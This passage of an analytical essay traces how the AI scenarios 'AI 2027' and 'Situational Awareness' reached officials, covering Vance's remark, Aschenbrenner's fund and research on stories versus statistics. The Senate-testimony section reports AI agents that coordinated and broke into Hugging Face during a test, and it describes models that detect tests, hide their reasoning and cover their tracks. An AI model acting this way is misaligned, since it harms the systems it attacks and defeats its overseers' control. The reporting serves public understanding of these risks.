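Politicians rarely have time to look for long essays, so aides are an obvious channel. After Vance's interview, the writer Patrick McKenzie pointed out that senior politicians and their staff will have an "information diet" whether anyone likes them or not, and asked his readers whether they would rather supply it themselves or leave it to a television pundit. In *AI #117*, the blogger thezvi quoted him under the heading "Write That Essay" and gave Ivanka Trump and Vance as two examples of who might be reading. Neither writer identified an aide who had passed on either document. Aides probably matter a great deal, but their role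 in these two cases is an inference from how political offices usually work.

There is better evidence that the authors sought out officials. A few weeks after the release, Kokotajlo and colleagues invited people involved in AI policy to join the tabletop exercise that congressional staffers have played, and the AI Futures Project offers to run it for groups that ask. Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers, company heads and investors by the time Fortune profiled him. These meetings mostly came after the texts had made their authors well known, so they explain how the ideas kept circulating better than how they first reached government. The meetings may have changed more minds than the texts did, because staffers can ask questions in a meeting and get answers. No public record shows what the officials concluded from them.

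### The hedge fund

Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness LP, began with money from Friedman, his investing partner Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison. Their backing suggested that serious investors believed the essay. Sholto Douglas, a friend at Anthropic, described the fund to Fortune as a "theory of change", in which Aschenbrenner would get people in finance to listen to him by betting his own money. A spokesperson said that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth invested in the fund.

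The fund's early results strengthened this reputation. It gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and grew to more than $1.5 billion. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that January, technology shares fell, and the fund bought while others sold. Graham Duncan, an investor in the fund, told Fortune that a major technology fund had reportedly kept its shares after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine."

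These gains came too late to explain the essay's first success, because Ivanka Trump had posted about it the previous September. They better explain why important people still wanted to meet Aschenbrenner in 2025.

The fund also gave him a financial interest in people believing him. It bought shares in chip makers, power companies and data centre businesses, which would gain if companies and governments spent on AI as heavily as he had predicted in the essay. He had spoken openly about the opportunity, telling Patel that investors could "maybe make 100x" if markets suddenly took AGI seriously. Officials who met him could make decisions that affected his holdings, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

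AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) reports that the fund grew to as much as US$45 billion before its losses (the headline uses Singapore dollars). Aschenbrenner had borrowed to enlarge his bets. When AI shares fell suddenly in July 2026, his banks demanded more collateral, and the fund nearly collapsed before it sold much of its portfolio to Citadel. On 24 July he wrote to investors that the fall was a buying opportunity.

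The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, yet it was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Both figures can be true only if the first half of the year had been extraordinary:

1.885 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 5.4

Someone who invested in the fund in January had nearly doubled their money by the end of September, while someone who backed the same view of the future by investing at the start of July had lost about two-thirds of theirs. The fund must therefore have been worth about 5.4 times as much per share at the end of June as at the start of January.

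Trading results do not test the essay's AI forecasts. A fund that has borrowed heavily can fail during a brief fall in prices even if AGI arrives when its manager expects. Share prices also depend on what other investors expect and how far earlier prices already reflected those expectations. The gains of 2025 were therefore poor evidence for the forecasts, although some investors treated them as proof of foresight.

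It is better to compare the predictions with events, as Dubach does in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Aschenbrenner's essay looks strong on the rush to build gas-fired power for data centres, but weaker on politics. He expected the US government to take charge of AI development and guard it closely, and asked rhetorically whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. A huge AI data centre was later under construction there, and in November 2025 the US government authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

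### The essays that vanished

Both documents are very long, were written by former insiders, and had a free website and a long interview with Patel. It is unclear whether these features helped them succeed or are just common among people who write about AI, because most such essays vanish and nobody has counted how many of the forgotten ones had the same features.

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is the closest thing to a controlled comparison for his 2025 one, and it did not get him invited onto national talk shows. By 2025, ChatGPT had made AI a mainstream subject, Kokotajlo had quarrelled publicly with OpenAI, and a popular writer and a newspaper column helped launch the new scenario. These changes gave it a much larger audience, but they are not evidence that it was more accurate than the old one.

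The Centre for Future Generations designed *Advanced AI possible futures* to help policymakers, but it is much less well known than *AI 2027*. It is a set of scenarios with ten endings, and it lists the assumptions behind each scenario. In one of them, AI reaches a technical plateau and settles into narrow uses. A ministry planning for an uncertain future might find this set more useful than a single story that ends in extinction or a lucky escape.

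Two texts from February 2026 spread faster than either of the famous ones. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X. The plain letter to friends and family outside the industry compared the moment to the weeks before Covid shut everything down. It drew tens of millions of views, although X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen. Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published a scenario written as a memo from June 2028, after AI has taken so many office jobs that unemployment has passed 10% and share prices have crashed. Shares in software and payment companies fell on the next trading day, and financial journalists partly blamed the memo.

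Shumer wrote for the general public and Citrini for investors, and both audiences responded quickly. *AI 2027* drew only about a million visitors in its first weeks, but the vice president had read it within seven weeks.

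## Which leaders read them and what they said

The evidence that Vance read *AI 2027* is one sentence from an interview mostly about other things. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) spent about 50 minutes on immigration, trade and Vance's religion before turning to AI.

### The exchange in Rome

Douthat began by asking Vance how likely he thought it was that AI would transform the economy during the administration's term. He also asked how much Vance worried about the downsides, given that "the last guest on this podcast", Kokotajlo, "was making prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom". But Douthat narrowed the second question to AI's effects on culture, "not even on the apocalyptic scale", so he wasn't asking about extinction.

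Vance first discussed jobs, and he was optimistic. He said that people in the 1970s had expected cash machines to put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers now, doing slightly different work for pretty good wages. He thought truck drivers would sleep more and earn more, and he did not expect three million of them to lose their jobs. When Douthat pointed out that others were forecasting faster change, Vance agreed that he expected "a relatively slow pace of change". The blogger thezvi called the bank-teller comparison a "zombie argument", because it fails once AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into.

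Vance said he really worried about AI's effects on nearly everything outside the economy. He thought dating apps had already made it harder for young men and women to talk to each other. He feared that millions of American teenagers would become attached to chatbots that "don't have their best interests at heart" and then find ordinary people less satisfying. He had talked about this with Pope Leo XIV earlier that day.

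He then turned to defence, saying the country could "very soon" wake up in a world without cybersecurity, where nobody could count on their bank account being safe and AI had made communications in space hostile or useless. He said this worried him and that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist, and went on to his last question about AI.

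He asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, again excluding the extreme case, which he called "the ultimate Skynet scenario" after the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also brought up "the arms race component", which Vance had not mentioned among his worries about AI. Vance said that he didn't know, because China might not pause, and people have since disagreed about what he meant. Vance ended by saying that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI but the Church was, and that he hoped Pope Leo would make this part of his papacy.

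### How much the remark proves

Vance's statement is fairly good evidence that he reached the second rung of the ladder, reading. He did not name *AI 2027*, but he almost certainly meant it, because the New York Times had published Kokotajlo's interview about it four days before he and Douthat spoke. He also said he had skipped the podcast, and someone trying to flatter the host would have been less likely to admit that. He didn't say how much he had read, and someone who had finished the story but none of the five supplements could honestly say they had read "the paper."

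There is much less evidence that he believed it, and his answer about jobs suggests he didn't. In the scenario, AI systems far surpass every human expert by the end of 2027. Someone who expected that would probably not answer a question about the next few years by talking about bank tellers. He was more concerned about cybersecurity. He mentioned the scenario right after that topic, and its plot includes China stealing an AI model, so it may have contributed to his concern. But vice presidents also get intelligence briefings about hacking. He may have accepted the part of the scenario that matched what he already feared and discounted the rest.

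Vance barely reached the fourth rung, repetition. He didn't mention OpenBrain, the stolen model, the committee's vote or either ending, and Douthat didn't ask about them. The public would have learned more from his answer to one follow-up question about the endings than from his remark. The two men didn't discuss any decision, so only Vance's later conduct could show whether he acted on what he had read.

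By July 2026, Axios was stating as fact that Vance had read the scenario. He probably had, but its article did not mention that the claim rested on his own word or that he had given no opinion of the text.

### Other readers

The other known cases are weaker, either because the person held no office or because the evidence shows only that somebody had heard of the document. The table starts with the cases that have the best evidence of reading.

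| Who | Document | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, vice president | *AI 2027* | His own statement in an interview | He read at least part of it |
| Ivanka Trump, no office | *Situational Awareness* | Her own public post | She probably read it, and she praised it |
| Sriram Krishnan, White House adviser | *AI 2027* | His own public complaint | He knew of it |
| Unnamed policymakers and security officials | *Situational Awareness* | Anonymous reports in Fortune | They passed it around, and some probably read it |
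| A member of the House of Lords | *AI 2027* | A mention in a question to a minister | The member knew of it |

Ivanka Trump's post is as direct as Vance's remark. She had advised her father in his first term, but when she posted, she could only have influenced policy through other people.

No aide appears to have said on the record that a president, prime minister or cabinet member read either text. The closest statement is Krishnan's complaint about the scenario's dates, but he was speaking for himself, and the complaint doesn't show whether he had discussed the scenario with anyone above him.

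On 22 January 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer asked how the British government was preparing for the risks "highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027". The minister's reply began with the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced models. The peer apparently expected other members to recognise the title, or at least not to object to it, but the question included no details from the scenario.

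Two weeks earlier, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had told the Lords that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity. His sources are easier to trace. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), he thanks the campaign group ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech. He also quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warning that autonomous systems "may evade human oversight and control". A politician can therefore learn of the main worry in *AI 2027* from campaigners and an intelligence chief.

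Members of Congress had other sources as well. In June 2025, five weeks after Vance's interview, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who was working on an "AGI Safety Act", and Representative Jill Tokuda, who called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Tokuda credited the testimony of a witness, Mark Beall. Krishnamoorthi illustrated the danger with a clip from *The Matrix*. Transformer praised the lawmakers' "situational awareness", but that is an ordinary phrase and isn't evidence that any of them had read Aschenbrenner.

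Senator Ted Cruz made the statement closest to Vance's, but about a much shorter text. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned in a thread of posts that AI could cause human extinction. Cruz then said on television that he had "read that whole tweet thread", according to AInauten's *Lawmakers blast AI companies after researcher warns of human extinction by 2030*. Vance did not say that he had read all of *AI 2027*.

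No minister or head of government in the European Union or elsewhere is widely known to have said they read either document. This is only weak evidence that none of them did, because anyone can read a free website without mentioning it. Vance is the only sitting leader on the short list of named readers.

### From author to witness

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026). The hearing was held by Josh Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census.

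A break-in that July at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, prompted the hearing. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave these figures at the hearing, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

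Hawley had already sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the incident, with answers due by 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Sanders had arranged a briefing for senators from both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to be the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in.

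Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He did not mention *AI 2027* in his five-minute statement, but he made much the same argument, with real companies in place of OpenBrain. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence by trying to automate their own research, and he guessed that they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. The people who now manage AI systems would then be more like a board of directors overseeing a company made up entirely of AIs, and would depend on the AIs' explanations to know what was going on.

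In the 2025 scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, OpenBrain's staff can't tell whether Agent-3, an invented model, has become more honest or better at lying. He told the senators that real companies were heading for the same position. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, their written reasoning is getting harder to monitor, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to cover up what they have done. He said the field was more like psychology than engineering, and that a company might believe it had solved the problem when it had only "applied some duct tape that will fall off later". He could now use a real incident to make the point, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

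He also made recommendations, which the team had left out of *AI 2027*. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on its premises. Kokotajlo wanted much more openness. He compared METR's position to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also wanted the government to shift computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, he said, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about half of their computing power on AI research and development. He suggested reducing that share to 10%, as an example.

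No senator appears to have cited the scenario. Liu and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes senators discussing legal liability, safety standards, fraud and competition with China. Reporters could easily have left out a passing mention, but they would probably have covered a senator who built an argument on a story the vice president had read.

Hawley's main proposal was to make AI companies liable for reckless design. He had announced it the day before the testimony, as Roll Call reported, so he can't have got it from there. Kokotajlo's warning about putting AIs in charge of making other AIs started a debate about China, which his statement had not mentioned. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let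 AI agents "go crazy", according to Liu.

Both news reports introduced Kokotajlo by his position at the AI Futures Project rather than by his work on *AI 2027*. The scenario had made him well known, which probably helped him get the invitation. But the other four witnesses were invited without having written a famous scenario. They were a law professor, an executive from an industrial cybersecurity company, Painter, and the head of another group that tests AI models.

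Five days later Kokotajlo testified to the New York City Council, this time under subpoena. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he repeated the line about duct tape and told the council that OpenAI had taken days to discover what its agents were doing. Coxon testified voluntarily at the same hearing, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind after it signed a Pentagon contract he opposed, testified under subpoena. The council had convened all 51 members to consider a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin, so these proposals, like Hawley's, came before the testimony.

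## Whether stories persuade better than statistics and reports

Vance's remark about *AI 2027* shows that he remembered it, but not that it changed his mind. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on whether stories change minds, and whether they do so better than figures or arguments. Most of their subjects were students or people paid to answer surveys online. A few experiments tested elected politicians and their staff, and in those the evidence for stories looks weaker.

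### Absorption and belief

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation." Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, described it as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feelings focus on the events of the story. People test an argument against their own knowledge and opinions, but someone absorbed in a story temporarily loses touch with that knowledge, including facts that contradict the story.

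Green and Brock expected absorption to change beliefs partly because absorbed readers would argue back less. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had suggested that people believe what they read by default and that disbelieving takes effort, which a reader caught up in a plot is unlikely to make. Vivid imagery could also make an imagined event feel like a real experience, and people form strong attitudes from experience. Readers may also grow attached to characters and adopt their views, though this probably matters less for *AI 2027*, whose main characters are a company and its AI models.

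To measure absorption, Green and Brock wrote a questionnaire of 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." They took their main test story, "Murder at the Mall", from a true account in a bestselling book. In the story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. A reader could easily conclude that shopping centres are dangerous or that such patients need closer supervision, although the story doesn't argue for a policy.

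In the first experiment, 97 students read the story. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common, scoring 11.35 against 10.26 on an index combining two questions with eight possible answers each. They also wanted somewhat tighter supervision of patients, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Green and Brock told some students the story was journalism and the others that it was fiction. This made no difference to how absorbed they were or, on the whole, to what they believed afterwards. So when a columnist calls *AI 2027* science fiction, the label may do little to make it less persuasive.

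Green and Brock checked whether people who already think the world is violent simply get more absorbed in violent stories. They asked 50 students for their opinions several weeks before the students read the story, and these opinions didn't predict absorption. Their fourth experiment, with 258 people, is better evidence. They gave some readers instructions that reduced absorption, and those readers ended up with beliefs less like the story's. Such instructions don't always work. In the second experiment, a number of the students asked to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader said they got caught up in the murder and failed to do it.

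The second experiment also tested whether absorbed readers are less critical. After reading, 69 students went back over the story and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled about four on average, and the less absorbed half more than ten. This fits the theory, but noticing mistakes could also be what stops readers from staying absorbed. The blogger titotal found the worst faults in the *AI 2027* timelines model by running its code, which is very different from being absorbed in a story.

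Green and Brock compared readers who were more absorbed in a story with readers who were less absorbed in it. Their results are evidence that a story can change beliefs, but not that it persuades better than statistics on the same subject would.

### What people remember a day later

Green and Brock's students gave their opinions soon after reading, but a politician may not need what they have read until weeks later. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested how much of the effect survives one day. They told participants about three imaginary products, each with a set of reviews, and asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen review was positive. Participants started with no reason to expect more good reviews than bad ones. They then received a statistic about one product, for example that 4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For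 another, they received a story, which gave the verdict of a single review and six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one story, the reviewer gets stale fish and rude service at a sushi restaurant. Participants received no further information about the third product.

The participants gave their estimates straight away and again the next day, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $30. The final sample was 985 people.

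| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief straight away (percentage points) | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Shift in belief one day later (percentage points) | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Share who remembered what kind of information they got and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

The statistic was slightly more persuasive at first, but by the next day the story was more than twice as persuasive. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the version published in a journal, reports that the effect on beliefs shrank over one day by 73% for statistics and 32% for stories. The researchers left out anyone whose belief moved the wrong way after a statistic, which probably makes the initial effect of statistics look a little too large. But the memory results don't depend on the initial estimates, and they show the same gap. Only 7% of participants could repeat the statistic they had seen.

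Graeber and colleagues attribute the gap to interference, in which people confuse similar memories. Review figures for different products look alike, while only one restaurant's story mentioned Justin. The gap grew as the researchers increased the number of products from one to three to six, and it almost disappeared among people who correctly remembered what they had been told. The advantage of stories was therefore mainly that more people remembered them. The researchers could also make a statistic's effect last longer by asking people to imagine a typical review to go with it.

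This may be the best experimental argument for writing a scenario. Officials read far more than six sets of figures a week, so interference should be much worse for them than for the participants, and a story about a company called OpenBrain is easy to tell apart from a pile of reports. But the advantage may not last, because the stories' effects faded faster when the researchers made the stories more alike. If every group with a view on AI publishes a scenario with specific dates, officials will start to mix those up too.

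A story can also keep some of its influence after readers learn that it doesn't apply. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) showed 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on an imaginary company, either alone or with a short story that supported it. In some cases, participants then learned that the verdict was about a different company and was therefore irrelevant. Their beliefs still differed from the starting point by 4.2 percentage points if they had read a story, and by about one point if they had seen only the verdict. People were also more confident in the beliefs that the stories had distorted. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them. The extra effect disappeared when the stories neither praised nor criticised the company.

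The correction to the *AI 2027* timelines model came out months after Vance and most other early readers had seen the story. The bug it disclosed was a much smaller error than describing the wrong company, but the experiment still gives reason to doubt that readers who heard about the correction fully adjusted their expectations. Musolff and colleagues also cite an experiment in which experts were more likely to choose words over numbers when their goal was to persuade rather than inform, so communicators seem to know about this advantage.

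### Legislators, staff and officials

Unlike the people in these experiments, politicians usually know their party's position already, and campaigners send them stories all the time. In 2009 the public health researcher Ross Brownson and colleagues wrote four versions of a policy brief about breast cancer screening. Two centred on a story and two on data, and each contained figures for either the reader's state or the local area. The researchers emailed one version to each participant, according to a review of such trials, *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* (Petkovic, Welch and colleagues, 2016).

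The 291 respondents were legislators, legislative staff and executive officials from six US states. All three groups found the briefs clear and credible, with average ratings of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5. When asked whether they would use the brief, staff gave the highest ratings to the story with state figures, and legislators to the data with state figures. Both results were statistically significant, but chance may have played a part because about 24 people in each group read each of the four briefs. If the difference is real, a story might appeal more to the aide who decides what goes into the briefing papers than to the politician who reads them.

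Two larger experiments tested the same messages on the public and on politicians. In 2019, Niederdeppe, Winett and colleagues randomly assigned 4,363 members of an online panel to read one of four messages in favour of state spending on childcare, or no message (*Evidence-Based Message Strategies to Increase Public Support for State Investment*, 2021). One message told the story of Alisha and Jason, who both need to work but can't find good childcare for their two children. *Storytelling for Social Change* (Winett and Niederdeppe, 2022) reports that the team then invited every legislator in a national database to a similar experiment, and 623 took part.

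The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *What Research Tells Us About Effective Advocacy Might Surprise You* (2022) reports that the story worked well on the public, especially on people who had been most opposed to the policy, but failed with legislators and seemed to widen the political divide between them. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) gives the legislators' results in full. A story that persuades ordinary readers may therefore not persuade politicians. The legislators may have recognised the story as a request for money and reacted to that. If so, a scenario that makes no recommendation, like *AI 2027*, might provoke less resistance.

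Storytellers also have limited control over the lesson readers take away. Winett and Niederdeppe recall an earlier study of childhood obesity in which Niederdeppe used a story meant to show how society contributes to obesity. The story mentioned in passing that a boy's favourite video game was *Doom*, and readers took this as a sign of bad parenting and blamed the family. A scenario as long as *AI 2027* contains hundreds of such details, and different readers may remember different ones, such as AI systems deceiving their makers or China stealing a model.

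In 2022, Brownson's group ran another trial, this time with local officials such as mayors and county commissioners. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which each official saw one of four briefs on how zoning rules could help reduce obesity. The standard brief gave the evidence in plain language. The second presented the risks with simple comparisons and graphics, the third told stories about people living in two differently zoned neighbourhoods, and the fourth mixed stories with risks.

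| Share of officials who agreed | Standard | Risks | Stories | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brief affected me emotionally | 26% | 28% | 39% | 36% |
| It gave a strong reason to act | 59% | 52% | 32% | 42% |
| I am likely to use it | 43% | 47% | 37% | 40% |

Only the middle row shows a statistically significant difference (p = .004). The researchers compared the briefs on seven questions, so one difference could look significant by chance, but this one remains significant after a strict correction for that (0.004 × 7 = 0.028). The stories may have moved the officials, but the officials were much less likely to see them as a reason to act. The sample is a serious weakness because only 331 of the 7,950 invited officials (about 4%) finished the survey, and people who finish a survey about policy briefs probably like evidence more than their colleagues do.

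Reports have limits too. Petkovic and colleagues found six randomised trials of evidence summaries written for health policymakers and managers. The summaries seemed slightly easier to understand than the full reviews, but made little or no difference to what people knew or believed, or to whether they used the evidence. In an older survey cited by Dodson and colleagues, policymakers said they read in detail only 27% of what they received and never got to 35% of it. Evidence can also affect legislators differently by party. In a trial that Dodson and colleagues describe, sending state legislators economic evidence about their own state increased their interest in the material, but only among Democrats.

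The most impressive result for any format comes from a technical briefing. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, a trial of ways to get research to state legislators, cites an experiment in which legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support the bill. Those legislators had a a decision to make, whereas most briefs and nearly all scenarios arrive when there is nothing to vote on. The same paper cites evidence that emotional and threatening language made legislators more likely to open research sent to them by email. A frightening story may therefore be good at getting a politician to look at a subject, while a briefing may be better at getting a vote once a bill exists.

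### Stories and talks about distant risks

Few people have experienced a catastrophe caused by AI, so warnings about it have to make a distant risk feel close. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that helps people write a story about how a distant event would affect their own lives. The program asks users about their circumstances and writes an opening scene based on their answers. It also predicts how the event would affect them and suggests the next few words whenever they pause. In the scenario for the first experiment, with 1,007 people, cuts to science funding had left the participant waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. In the scenario for the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's daily life.

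Some participants read a story written by experts instead, and others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers then measured how close the risk felt and how much people supported policies to address it. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. A gain of 0.36 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

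| Effect of writing a personalised story | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the experts' story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the experts' story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The experts' story is the part of the experiment most like *AI 2027*, because everyone reads the same text. Subtracting the first row from the second, and the third from the fourth, gives rough estimates of the story's own effect, which the researchers did not test themselves. The story made the risks feel closer by about 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations, but it changed policy support by only about −0.06 for science funding and 0.13 for satellite security. These estimates suggest that a well-written story can make a danger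 feel real without changing what people want the government to do.

The comparison is cleaner for satellites than for science funding. The experts' satellite story came from a NATO workshop and described the same kind of attack. Their science story described a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, not a 14-month wait for an appointment. The researchers had expected to change more minds about satellites because the topic is less politically divisive. People who knew little about a topic also tended to change their views more. On science funding, the program had almost no effect on the policy views of people already fairly familiar with the issue.

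In the researchers' statistical model, the program changed attitudes mainly by making the risk feel close to participants' own lives, and it had no separate effect through absorption in the story. They didn't vary closeness and absorption independently, so the model can't show which one caused the change. If closeness does matter more, the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise may affect officials more than its scenario does, because a congressional staffer who plays it has to make decisions inside the story.

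The other recent study is about AI itself, but it tested a talk rather than a story. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after surveys of 89 of them.

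Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. The medians exaggerate the change because people chose from broad ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change theirs.

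Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The sample is too small to show that experts become more sceptical, but the result matches the satellite and science experiments, where views on familiar topics were harder to change.

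The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and it started out far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Without a control group, there is no way to separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of answering the same question twice or sitting among people who seemed to agree. Soares also had an interest in the result, as both the speaker and one of the researchers. At most, the survey shows that opinions can change without a story, after an hour of argument.

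### From these readers to a vice president

The memory experiments probably apply to Vance better than the other experiments do, because almost everyone forgets figures. His remark in Rome fits their findings. He remembered the paper and who wrote it, and mentioned it while discussing something that worried him, but he gave no date or probability from it. The remark is only one sentence, though, and a politician who remembered every number might also have left them out of a conversation like that.

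The experiments also give some reason to think the scenario made the danger feel closer to Vance, but this doesn't show that it changed his policy views. Stories written by experts hardly moved policy support in the satellite and science experiments, and the local officials were less likely to find a good reason to act in stories than in a standard brief. Vance was also not a newcomer to AI, since he had worked as a technology investor, and newcomers' views changed most.

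The legislators' reaction to the childcare story is harder to apply to AI scenarios, because childcare spending already divided the parties in 2019 and a story could remind legislators which side they were on. AI was a less settled party issue in May 2025, so Vance may have been more open to a story about it than those legislators were to the story of Alisha and Jason. If so, scenarios would become less useful for reaching politicians as the parties take firmer positions on AI.

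The experimental stories also took minutes to read, while *AI 2027* can take hours. A long story gives a reader more time to become absorbed but more chances to skim or give up. The experimenters also decided who read what. Vance either chose to read the scenario or had staff who thought it worth his time, so he may already have been interested in its subject.

Researchers could test the scenario on people whose jobs are closer to the vice president's. They could give the story to some congressional staffers, its supplements to others and an unrelated text to a third group, then ask all of them when they expect AGI and what they think of a specific bill, both immediately and a month later. Even then, a staffer can change a survey answer without having to persuade anyone. A vice president who changes his mind about AI has to persuade a president, a party and the companies that would have to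 obey the new policy, and most of them will not have read the story.

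## How official reports and earlier stories reached governments

The 756-page final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is one of the most influential documents in American AI policy, even though it is dry and few politicians can have read all of it. Congress set up the commission in 2018, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commissioners approved the report unanimously and sent it to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

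### The commission's report

The 15 commissioners wanted $40 billion for AI research and development, a two-generation lead over China in chipmaking, and a large tax credit for chipmakers, according to ETCentric's *National Security Commission on AI Pinpoints Chinese Threat*. They also wanted the intelligence agencies to fully automate many tasks by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

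NSCAI's *The Final Report* has 16 chapters of conclusions and separate "Blueprints for Action" that detail the steps for carrying them out. Its appendices contain draft legislation and a funding table, so an aide who agreed with a recommendation could start from the commission's bill text and funding figures instead of producing their own.

The commissioners began making their case before the final report. Samp and Chambliss (2020) described a set of quarterly recommendations from the year before, which already included stronger export controls and closer screening of investment. So officials had known some of the main ideas for months when the final report arrived.

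Some of the people involved then went to work for the government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the report shaped both the policy and who carried it out. Its main evidence is a WIRED article that traced the key work on the October 2022 export controls to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had served on the commission, but he left to run the research organisation RAND three months before the controls came out. The other two whom Transformer names, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers, but they were linked to the think tank rather than the commission.

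The controls restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The commissioners had asked for tighter controls on the equipment, so their request plausibly influenced the decision, but the US government was already moving toward such restrictions. In 2020 the first Trump administration had cut off the Chinese company Huawei from chips made with American technology.

By 2022 the White House also wanted more than the commissioners had asked for. One of the commission's best-known targets was to stay a couple of generations ahead. Three weeks before the controls, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that this was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible. He was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work, so the commission's network clearly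 still had access to the White House.

Other recommendations had less effect. The commissioners called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, but the Pentagon's budget request for AI slightly more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Biden did not create the technology council that the commissioners wanted the vice president to chair. Congress did pass a tax credit for chip makers in 2022, but senators had proposed one in June 2020, nine months before the final report.

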